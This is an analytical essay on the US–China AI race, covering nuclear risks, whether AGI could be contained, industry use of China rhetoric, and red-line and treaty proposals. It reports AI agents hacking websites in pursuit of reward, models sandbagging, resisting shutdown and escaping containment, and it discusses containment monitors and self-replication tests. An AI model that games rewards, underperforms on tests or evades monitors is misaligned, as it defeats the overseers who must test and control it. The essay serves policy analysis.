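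Some nuclear risks would arise even if nobody built superintelligence. As armies automate, officials have less time to decide what to do in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power may be tempted to let AI decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. Several countries have given assurances about human control of nuclear weapons, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep them. AI might misread a situation that a person would understand, or an enemy might manipulate the AI, and officials used to trusting its advice might not notice.

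Governments could also misjudge their strength. A country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its opponent had already hacked its command systems, so both sides could go to war expecting to win. James Fearon may be right that countermeasures would protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, but a government that feared otherwise might still fire early in a crisis.

AI could also make war less likely. Rendall and colleagues note that it might give leaders better information, help them monitor arms control agreements, and make fewer mistakes from anger or fear. Nobody can say yet whether these effects will outweigh the ones that make war more likely.

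These dangers are also a problem for Tegmark's alternative. He counts today's military AI as tool AI, because commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. If both countries developed military tools at full speed, they could have less time to think in a nuclear crisis even without building AGI. A system could meet standards for human control and still be unsafe to use in a standoff.

### Would the winner lose control?

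The race is suicidal, in Tegmark's sense, because the winner loses control of its AI. A war might be avoided, and a lucky country might keep its democracy, so the argument depends on this loss of control, which is also the hardest step to establish.

One reply in the forum discussion of *The Hopium Wars* was that a country could build AGI without releasing it. Its scientists would keep the system in a sealed laboratory, measure how dangerous it was, and test ways to control it. They would not give it real work until they were confident they could control it. Their findings would also help the government decide what treaties to seek and how to enforce them. Someone who believed this could favor racing without thinking it suicidal.

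Warnings might even make such a person race harder. If AGI is extremely dangerous, a government will badly want to study one before its enemies have one. The commenter who described this reasoning said the only argument that would discourage it is that the AI would escape from the laboratory too.

An AGI might not be able to escape containment, at least at first. Another commenter pointed out that AI agents depend on software that people can monitor. One program could check all the code an agent tried to run, and another could read everything it saved to its long-term memory. The commenter thought that a superintelligence would probably escape anyway, but that an AGI of roughly human ability probably wouldn't. If so, containment could be useful for a while, but developers would have to stop before the intelligence explosion or find a better method.

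Containment is also a serious drawback in a race, because developers who limited an AI's speed and checked all its actions would fall behind those who didn't. Even the commenter who described the sealed laboratory worried that companies would tighten their precautions only after an accident, and that the first escape of a sufficiently capable AI might leave no chance to do so. A spy could also steal a copy of the AI and run it without the precautions.

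A country gains little from an AGI it never uses. It could keep the system contained, ask it for weapon designs and have human engineers check them, though the engineers might not fully understand the designs. But Katzke and Futerman argue that much of superintelligence's military value comes from its ability to act on its own. The winner would therefore have to release the AI from containment to get the advantage it raced for.

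In 2026, OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The incident shows that a leading company can fail to restrain agents far less capable than a superintelligence. It doesn't show that the agents were seeking power, since an AI may break a rule just to score better on its task. It also doesn't show that people could never contain a superintelligence, but a company that can't reliably restrain today's agents has given no one a reason to trust it with much smarter ones.

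Other commenters thought alignment might be manageable. One, Noosphere89, proposed training AI on large artificial datasets that illustrate human values, before it becomes capable enough to deceive its evaluators. He also argued that a long list of failed methods proves little, because researchers need only one that works.

Another commenter wanted to start with an AI that follows instructions, which he considered much easier than giving it all of human morality. Developers would program it to think through the consequences of any major action and check them against its instructions and a written code of ethics, and would keep reminding it that it was a cautious assistant. If this worked well enough, the AI could help them align its more capable successors. He admitted that the plan was only the start of a case for safety, and said that a sane world would prohibit launching real AGI until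 people had carefully tested such methods in closed environments.

Tegmark was not persuaded, and told Noosphere89 that the plan contained no proofs, or even an estimate of the risk. He said it would be crazy to launch AGI on weaker evidence than regulators demand for an aeroplane. Noosphere89 answered that a formal proof would have to rule out every harmful thing the AI might do in the world, which nobody knows how to do. He preferred to combine several imperfect safeguards and hope that they didn't all fail in the same place.

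They were partly arguing about different questions. Tegmark has a good case that a government shouldn't license AGI based on an untested plan. But he also predicts that AGI will escape control, and the lack of a safety proof doesn't show that it will.

"Russian roulette" therefore describes the race better than "suicide". Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use the phrase in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, and they warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind a rival. Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence is arriving and that humanity could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but he strongly believes a good outcome is possible if the whole industry changes course.

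How people judge the gamble depends partly on what they think of dictatorship. Noosphere89 suggested that many supporters of the entente fear permanent authoritarian rule more than extinction. Another commenter replied that the two camps may agree about this more than they realise. Beijing can use AGI to rule forever only if it controls the AGI. Someone who expects every government to lose control of AGI will therefore worry less about Chinese tyranny, even if he agrees with Amodei about how tyrannical the Chinese leadership would be.

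Tegmark argues that even people who fear tyranny far more than extinction shouldn't build an AGI they have no convincing plan to control. He is right if their chance of controlling it is very low, but at 80 or 90% they may think the risk worth taking, particularly if they are sure China will build AGI anyway.

The danger would remain even if alignment succeeded. The commenter who wanted to start with obedient AI thought that if his methods worked, they would probably lead to a race or a world where different people controlled several AGIs. Those people could still go to war with one another.

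## The case that race talk serves industry

Tegmark thinks the people who want to race are making a mistake, and other critics suspect that many of them have a commercial motive. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling him that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang may have been sincere, but he also stood to gain if Trump believed him. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

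### Who told Washington it was in a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (May 2025) that the story of two countries racing for a decisive strategic advantage is fictional, and dangerous because people who act on it could make it true. He repeated the argument in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) and attributed the "powerful, yet misleading narrative" to American technologists and policymakers.

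Ó hÉigeartaigh means something narrower by "fiction" than the word suggests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes a passage in which he grants that AI may one day let the leading country keep its advantage indefinitely. He therefore accepts that Aschenbrenner could be right about the value of a lead, but denies that China is already trying to win one.

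In April 2026 he and three co-authors, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, followed with *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper on technology companies as power brokers in the US–China contest. Lu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, begins in 2017, when the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

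Other technology companies and executives have also cited competition with China to oppose regulation or seek military spending. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that if it restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, Chinese competitors would get ahead. His notes for the hearing also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, as the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) points out in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Palantir and Scale AI cited China when they argued for more military spending on AI, and the Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI".

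This history shows that companies used fear of China to get what they wanted, but not that they created that fear. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) comes closer to claiming that they did. It traces the repeated calls to "beat China" largely to people inside the industry, who by then had direct access to the White House through Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks.

The journalist Garrison Lovely made a similar charge against a government body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. In *China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race*, published the day after the commission called for an AGI Manhattan Project, he complained that it had not supplied references for its case. This matters because the commission's "neck and neck" claim wasn't specifically about AGI, and a project to beat China to AGI needs evidence that China is trying to build it. One reader replied that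 Lovely gave few references himself and that DeepSeek's latest model showed China was not far behind, though a Chinese company can build a good model without its government having decided to race for AGI.

At least one commissioner also had industry connections. Jacob Helberg, who defended the proposal to Reuters, advises Palantir's chief executive, according to Transformer. The project would have brought the industry government contracts. That is a reason to check the commission's evidence carefully, but it doesn't show whether the evidence is sound.

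### What OpenAI asked for

In early 2025 the Trump administration invited advice on its forthcoming AI Action Plan. OpenAI's reply, dated 13 March, used the race with China to support a list of requests.

On the first page of a document quoted by Abiri, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". A few pages later, it extended the warning to American state AI laws, arguing that they could burden companies with compliance work, which might make the country less competitive and undermine national security. It feared that a "patchwork" of such laws would slow innovation and endanger America's lead. It proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and the industry.

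China also served as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on the text and images that companies use to train their models. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found that every proposal invoked China.

OpenAI had a commercial reason for each of its requests before it mentioned China. Even if China had no AI industry, the company would still want to train on copyrighted work more freely, to answer to the federal government instead of fifty states, and to have federal agencies as customers.

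Some of the requests would nonetheless help in a real race. A country short of data centres would probably fall behind, whoever profited from building them. The argument against state laws is harder to assess because it depends on how much the laws would slow companies down. A required safety test that delayed a model by two weeks would do little harm to national security, even on Aschenbrenner's assumptions, and might catch something dangerous. If the delay were a year, he would have a serious objection. An official who hears only that regulation helps China can't tell which case applies.

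Google made a similar request, asking the federal government to override state laws that affect frontier models. In its submission, Anthropic endorsed American "dominance" and wanted the government to clear obstacles to rapid AI deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to become able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which never became law. Its supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The companies were by then making the same argument, though the timing doesn't prove that their submissions persuaded anyone, since many Republicans already disliked AI regulation.

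### How each government becomes the other's excuse

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its proponents believe that every month gained does more for national security than averting any danger that oversight would prevent. They plan to win first and write the rules afterwards.

An American official declines to regulate AI because China would not follow suit. Chinese officials see the Americans speeding up and relax their own rules. Each side can then cite the other's leniency as proof that it was right. Officials can reason this way without believing that AI is safe, as long as they believe restraint would hurt their own side more than the other.

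The American half of this is easy to document. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, he called its safeguards a threat to American technological leadership. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

Abiri admits that the Chinese half of his argument depends more on inference, because Chinese officials deliberate in private. His main example is China's July 2023 rules for generative AI. An early draft would have required a licence before any such service could launch, but the final version dropped this requirement, and Reuters judged it "far less onerous". Abiri's explanation is plausible, since Xi Jinping has told officials since 2018 to seize the high ground in core AI technologies.

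But China kept its security assessments, its register of algorithms and its rules on political content. These rules mostly protect the party, and they may do little to prevent loss of control. They do show that Beijing will slow its AI companies down when it cares enough about a danger, which weakens the American argument that any rule at home would hand the race to an unregulated rival. China also gave up much less regulation than Trump did, so the two halves of Abiri's argument don't quite match.

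Each government then brings its suspicions to international meetings. American officials reject a worldwide pause, arguing that authoritarian countries would ignore it, while China opposes any framework that might contain its progress. At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Countries that can't agree on limits sign statements of principle instead. The Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's AI safety summit that year, committed its signatories to little more than further meetings. The G7's reporting scheme for advanced AI is voluntary.

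Rivalry with China can't be the whole explanation, because the G7 governments chose a voluntary scheme even though China isn't a member. They may have worried about competing with one another, or disliked binding rules.

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, heard a more direct example at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, according to Transformer. The Trump administration had just published its Action Plan, and a Chinese participant said that its opening line about a race for dominance made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect of race talk inside China, which outsiders rarely see.

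Abiri also thinks that even if everyone who recommended the sacrifice were sincere, it would pay off only if a burst of speed produced a lasting lead, regulation slowed companies down, and arriving first made a country safer. He rejects all three assumptions.

His best evidence is that the American lead has shrunk. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power, and American AI companies attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024 against $9.3 billion for China's. He reports even sharper convergence on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. The MMLU figure may mislead, because the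 gap also shrinks when both models approach full marks. All these measurements also predate any intelligence explosion, when Aschenbrenner expects a lead of a few months to become decisive.

Abiri's discussion of the cost of regulation relies largely on studies of environmental rules, which have generally found small effects on competitiveness. AI may be different, but if it isn't, the finding helps explain the lobbying, because a rule can cost one company a great deal while barely affecting a contest between countries.

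### Interests on every side

The claim that China is racing to AGI may be true even if AI companies profit from making it. Whether China is racing depends on its plans, budgets and use of chips. Transformer offers evidence about Chinese policy, and that evidence counts for much more than the article's reporting on who paid for which advertisement.

Interests also differ within the industry. Nvidia, which makes most of its money from AI chips and wants to sell them in China, calls export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also resisted stricter controls, while Anthropic wants them tightened. All these companies can say they want America to win, but they draw opposite conclusions about what winning requires.

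The same thing happened when Trump succeeded Biden. Several of Biden's advisers feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, so they restricted chip sales. Trump's officials still spoke of a race, but often not one to AGI. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks argued that winning meant having the world run on American technology, including chips. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* accuses the administration of auctioning off China's access to advanced chips in return for a share of the proceeds.

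If people can cite the race with China to justify both selling chips and withholding them, the race explains neither policy very well. Its use on both sides fits what Sacks of New America calls Washington's "open secret", that anyone can get a proposal through by attaching the word China to it. But it also counts against the idea that companies invented the race to advance a single agenda.

Race talk also comes from outside industry. Yujia He and Richard Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, attribute the Cold War framing largely to state actors and policy pundits who see AI as vital to national security and ideological competition. Officials still talk this way. A Brookings podcast on the subject opened with a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race".

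The safety community helped build the race story that many of its members now oppose. The technology analyst Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that general concern about the misuse of advanced AI became concern about China in 2021 and 2022. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, funded both RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose former staff helped design Biden's chip controls.

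The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer. Transformer discloses this in Lu's article, along with the foundation's close links to Anthropic. A reader who distrusts every funded claim would also have to distrust the exposé.

People who want to race can make the same accusation against their critics. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Chinese users of OpenAI's platform who created social media posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. After Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI alongside two Chinese scientists, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said lawmakers like him were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. Beijing would probably benefit if Americans stopped building data centres. But whether data centres raise bills doesn't depend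 on who posts about it, and Sanders may be right about cooperation even if China's government agrees with him.

A company can also support regulation out of self-interest. The political scientist Jon Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that the firms asking for safety rules would benefit from them, because smaller competitors would find the rules harder to meet. He thinks visions of paradise and of apocalypse both help sell AI. He also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, so on his view both camps are arguing about something that almost certainly won't happen by then.

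### Separating belief from lobbying

Private documents would be the best evidence of whether executives believe what they say about China. They probably do if they describe China as a serious threat in internal memos and make plans on that basis, and probably don't if they bring it up internally only when drafting letters to Congress. The closest evidence so far is the intelligence official's verdict on Altman in 2017, which is one person's opinion of a conversation long before ChatGPT.

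Specific claims are also easier to test than general alarm. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Far more private money goes into AI in the United States, so this could be true only of a narrower category, such as government spending. A speaker who wants to inform Congress would specify the kind of spending and give a source for the number.

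People's willingness to make sacrifices for their beliefs is also some evidence of sincerity. Anthropic gives up little by supporting chip controls, since it doesn't sell chips and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic could lose much more under Amodei's proposal that the government be able to block dangerous models. Lindsay's suspicion would be easier to dismiss if the company backed rules that exempted small developers and applied mainly to firms like itself.

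Aschenbrenner has put money behind his views, through a hedge fund that reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. This suggests he really expects a huge expansion of AI. It is poor evidence of what he believes about China, because the fund would profit from the expansion whether or not China took part.

Someone who sincerely believes in a race to AGI should also want things that are bad for business, such as strict security against Chinese spies, even if it slows research. Aschenbrenner asks for this. A company that cites competition with China to oppose copyright law and safety tests, but resists expensive security, would be harder to believe.

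Changes of message are harder to interpret. In March 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane said that whoever won would build "the AI rails for the world". By the time of Trump's Beijing summit in May 2026, he was saying that AI transcends many of the usual trade issues, and Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) counted this among signs that AI leaders saw a need for global cooperation. He may have become more worried about the technology or noticed that the president wanted to make deals. Zuckerberg has been more consistent, and in August 2026 he was still recommending actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note.

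A better test would be how companies responded if Beijing accepted limits on AI that Washington could check. Companies that had opposed regulation only because China would ignore it could then support the same limits at home.

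## The case for dialogue, red lines and treaties

The cooperation camp wants Washington and Beijing to accept limits that range from a promise to warn each other about accidents to a ban on superintelligence. Supporters of these measures think a country can influence whether its rival races. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes this argument and adds that cooperation would bring most of the benefits people expect from winning, with much less risk.

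### From a hotline to a ban

Incident notification would require the smallest concession from the two governments. Each would promise to tell the other when one of its AI systems did something dangerous, and neither would have to stop building anything. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

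The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 could carry such assurances, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings. But in mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash. Without a definition, either government can avoid reporting an embarrassing event by deciding that it isn't an incident.

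Joint safety research would require the two countries to share knowledge as well as warnings. Scientists already do some of this. The steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) included Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, along with Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry group. They took part as individuals and did not commit any government or company to anything.

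If American researchers find a better way to detect deception in an AI system, they lose little by sharing it with Chinese colleagues, because an escaped Chinese AI would endanger Americans too. But some safety research also makes AI more useful. A method that makes a model follow instructions reliably would improve weapons as well as household assistants, so governments would probably share tests more readily than training methods.

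Red lines would ban particular behaviours, capabilities or uses of AI but leave development otherwise unrestricted. Verified limits on development would also restrict which systems each country could train, and would let the other country check compliance. A moratorium would stop all work on superintelligence.

The more demanding the commitment, the more a country loses if it complies and its rival cheats. If it honestly reports its accidents while its rival hides them, it suffers some embarrassment, but if it stops training frontier models while its rival continues, it may lose the race. The stronger proposals therefore depend heavily on verification.

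### How the scientists' dialogues work

The best-known proposals for red lines come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Four computer scientists convened the first meeting in October 2023: Bengio, of the University of Montreal; Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley; and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have each won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu.

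The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings and takes no money from corporate AI labs, according to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Its co-founder Fynn Heide also helped write *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for people who run such events. In it, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) drew on research about unofficial diplomacy and called the meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks.

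Chinese participants have included former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and the head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. North American participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. Few attend every meeting. Tegmark, for example, signed the statement from the first dialogue but not the next two.

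The participants usually spend a day or more discussing risks and possible rules, sign a consensus statement, and present it to people with more political influence. They met senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, and their audience in Venice included Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. None of the five dialogues has taken place in the United States, though any limit on the race would need the US government's consent.

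### Five statements in three years

The first dialogue took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI safety summit. Its participants wrote that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They asked governments to register powerful models, monitor large data centres and track accidents, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

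They also wanted "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies, but did not say where the lines should be. Developers would have to convince regulators beforehand that their systems would not cross them. In CHAI's announcement, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), Russell said that developers who couldn't do this "cannot build or deploy their systems".

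In March 2024 the second dialogue, in Beijing, produced the missing list. The signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed five red lines:

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** An AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers the creation of new systems at least as capable as the original, as well as exact copies.
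- **Power seeking.** An AI system must not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Help with weapons.** An AI system must not make anyone substantially better at designing weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks.** An AI system must not be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.
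- **Deception.** An AI system must not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

Regulators need the deception line to enforce the rest, since they can't rely on tests of a system that hides what it can do.

The signatories wanted each country to register large models and training runs, and to adopt rules that matched a global standard. International auditors would check those rules, and a country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. This threat might work on a small country that needs foreign customers, but it would be much harder to use against the United States or China, because their trading partners would suffer as well.

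The third meeting, in Venice in September 2024, dealt more with how governments would know that a red line was near. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability that suggest a model may soon cross a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it.

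The Venice signatories also asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over capabilities. They called for an international body to coordinate national regulators, and for research into ways for one state to check another's claims without learning its secrets.

By the fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists had come to see deception as a current problem. They wrote that some existing AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter by a Chinese AI safety organisation, notes the greater urgency but found that much of the rest repeated earlier statements. The signatories again asked for red lines, now specifying that countries must be able to verify them, and for research on systems that are safe by design. They included Hinton,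 Yao and Fu Ying, as well as xAI adviser Dan Hendrycks and a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun.

The latest dialogue took place in London in April 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the declaration's signatories warned that within a year people with very limited means would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They expected a similar but slower change in biology, where AI already outperformed experts with doctorates on some tasks relevant to designing pathogens.

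They proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. In the full text, which Tsinghua University also published, they asked for "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models to repair weaknesses before criminals found them. They also wanted countries to coordinate mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and they gave the United States and China particular responsibility for cooperation.

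This request is easier to agree to than the Beijing red lines. Neither government wants a criminal gang to be able to shut down its hospitals, and neither has to believe in superintelligence to want to prevent that. But a compact against misuse by criminals could leave both countries free to race to AGI. The London signatories mention loss of control mainly as a later danger, and treat today's cyberattacks as a warning of it.

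The five statements show that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on fairly specific rules. They are weaker evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because most people who attend a dialogue on catastrophic risk already take that risk seriously. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports Zhang's claim that governments, including China's, have drawn on the statements when making policy.

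### A deadline at the end of 2026

In September 2025, just before the UN General Assembly, The Future Society and its partners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asking governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers wanted the agreement to build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary promises, and to hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

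Governments had announced no such agreement by the time Trump and Xi met in November 2026. Washington and Beijing had only their new dialogue and incident channel. Shortly before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, had made a narrower proposal. They called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Developers would at first have to isolate advanced models from outside networks. Yann LeCun didn't sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. That view is compatible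 with the proposal, since engineers also use containment standards and accident registries to prevent ordinary failures.

Supporters of the Global Call want many different red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as well as autonomous weapons, AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights. A long list attracts more campaigners but also gives each government more reasons to refuse. Beijing, for example, is much more likely to accept a rule against AI-designed pathogens than one against political surveillance.

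It may help to separate what people do with AI from what AI does by itself, as the World Economic Forum (2025) does in discussing red lines. A ban on surveillance restricts governments that are using the technology as they intended, while a ban on self-replication restricts AI systems in ways that both governments should want if they hope to stay in charge. Zeng, Guan and colleagues want red lines to constrain both the systems and the people responsible for them, but two governments that distrust each other could start with limits on the systems.

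### What would make a red line binding

Almost everyone can agree that AI shouldn't copy itself without permission. But that agreement won't bind anyone until governments settle what counts as permission, how to test whether a system can copy itself, how much of that ability is too much, and what happens to a developer whose system has it.

Permission is already hard to define. A company might run a million copies of a model to serve its customers, and its software might start more automatically when demand rises. The rule does almost nothing if one engineer's standing approval covers them all, but the company can't run an ordinary service if a human has to approve each one. A workable rule might let the company's own systems start copies on registered servers, up to a fixed number, and forbid the model from placing a copy anywhere else.

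The ban on self-improvement is harder to define. AI companies already use their models to write code and evaluate other models, with human researchers in charge. A requirement for human approval would hardly slow an intelligence explosion if people could meet it by approving every suggestion without reading it. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how much of the research humans must direct, and how to measure that.

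Testers could check for self-replication in a sealed network that resembles the internet. They would give the model a modest budget and see whether it could get hold of its own files, rent a server, install itself there and keep running after someone switched off the original. They would need to run the test with instructions to escape to learn whether the model can copy itself, the ability the Beijing signatories wanted to rule out. They would also need to run it without those instructions to learn something about whether the model would copy itself unprompted.

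They would also need a threshold. Suppose the rule allows a model to succeed in no more than 1% of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a better than one-in-three chance of failing 100 times in a row. Testers would need about 300 consecutive failures to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. Even a 1% limit might be too lax for a system that gets many opportunities, because 10,000 attempts at that rate would produce about 100 escapes.

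These calculations assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model that recognised it was being tested might fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) says that China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI discussed reports of models sandbagging, resisting shutdown and breaking containment in September 2026. Chinese and American testers would therefore at least recognise the same problem. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for several dangers, including self-replication, and the laboratory assessed 18 leading models against them.

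Finally, the rule needs a consequence. The Oxford signatories proposed shutting down every copy immediately. That makes sense for a system that has escaped, but it is severe for one that has only shown in a sealed network that it can escape. A more proportionate rule might forbid the developer to release or further train such a model until independent experts approved its safeguards, and require a shutdown only after a real escape. In that case, the government would also have to warn other countries at once, because the copies might be on their servers.

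Someone outside the company would have to run or watch the test, or the developer would be judging its own product. The US and Chinese governments would therefore each need some reason to believe the other country's test results.

### The objection that fixed lines age badly

Liu Chong, of a think tank tied to China's security ministry, objects that fixed red lines go out of date because AI changes so fast. He prefers graded response levels, under which the authorities do more as the danger grows.

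The Beijing list gives him some support. In 2024 its signatories said no AI system should be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, the London signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. In what looks a lot like a graded response, they asked for testing, access controls and delayed releases rather than the immediate termination that the Oxford signatories had wanted.

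Defenders of red lines can reply that the cyberattack line was never enforced, and that ignoring a line doesn't make it obsolete. They can also point out that some lines stay relevant longer than others. A limit on the computing power used in training may mean little after a few years of better algorithms, but a system that deceives its regulators will be just as dangerous in 2035 as it is now. The Beijing signatories also called their list non-exhaustive and expected to add to it.

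Most supporters, too, want more than red lines alone. The Venice signatories proposed a graded system of early-warning thresholds that ends in a red line. Zhou Bowen made a similar proposal in Shanghai in 2024, with yellow lines for warnings and red lines for unacceptable risk.

The remaining disagreement is about whether the top of the scale should be an absolute prohibition. Liu's approach would let officials adapt to dangers that nobody foresaw. But if every response is open to judgement, a government leading the race will be tempted to rate its own system one level too low. A line that both governments accepted in advance gives them less room to do this. Liu's objection is strongest against numerical limits in a treaty that governments can't easily amend.

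### Treaties and a moratorium

Red lines would still allow a race to AGI, as long as nobody crossed them. People who think any superintelligence built with present methods would escape control therefore want governments to stop its development. Their proposals differ in what they would ban, who would enforce the ban and when it would end.

The shortest proposal is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The statement, whose signatories include Hinton and Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. It doesn't name an enforcer. The prohibition would still allow Tegmark's tool AI, but someone would have to decide whether a large project was an attempt at superintelligence or just an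 ambitious tool.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, tried to solve this problem in November 2025 with a draft international agreement. The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, whatever the developer intends to build. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twenty times as many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The draft would therefore prohibit training new models on the scale of those that companies have sold for years, though people could keep using existing ones.

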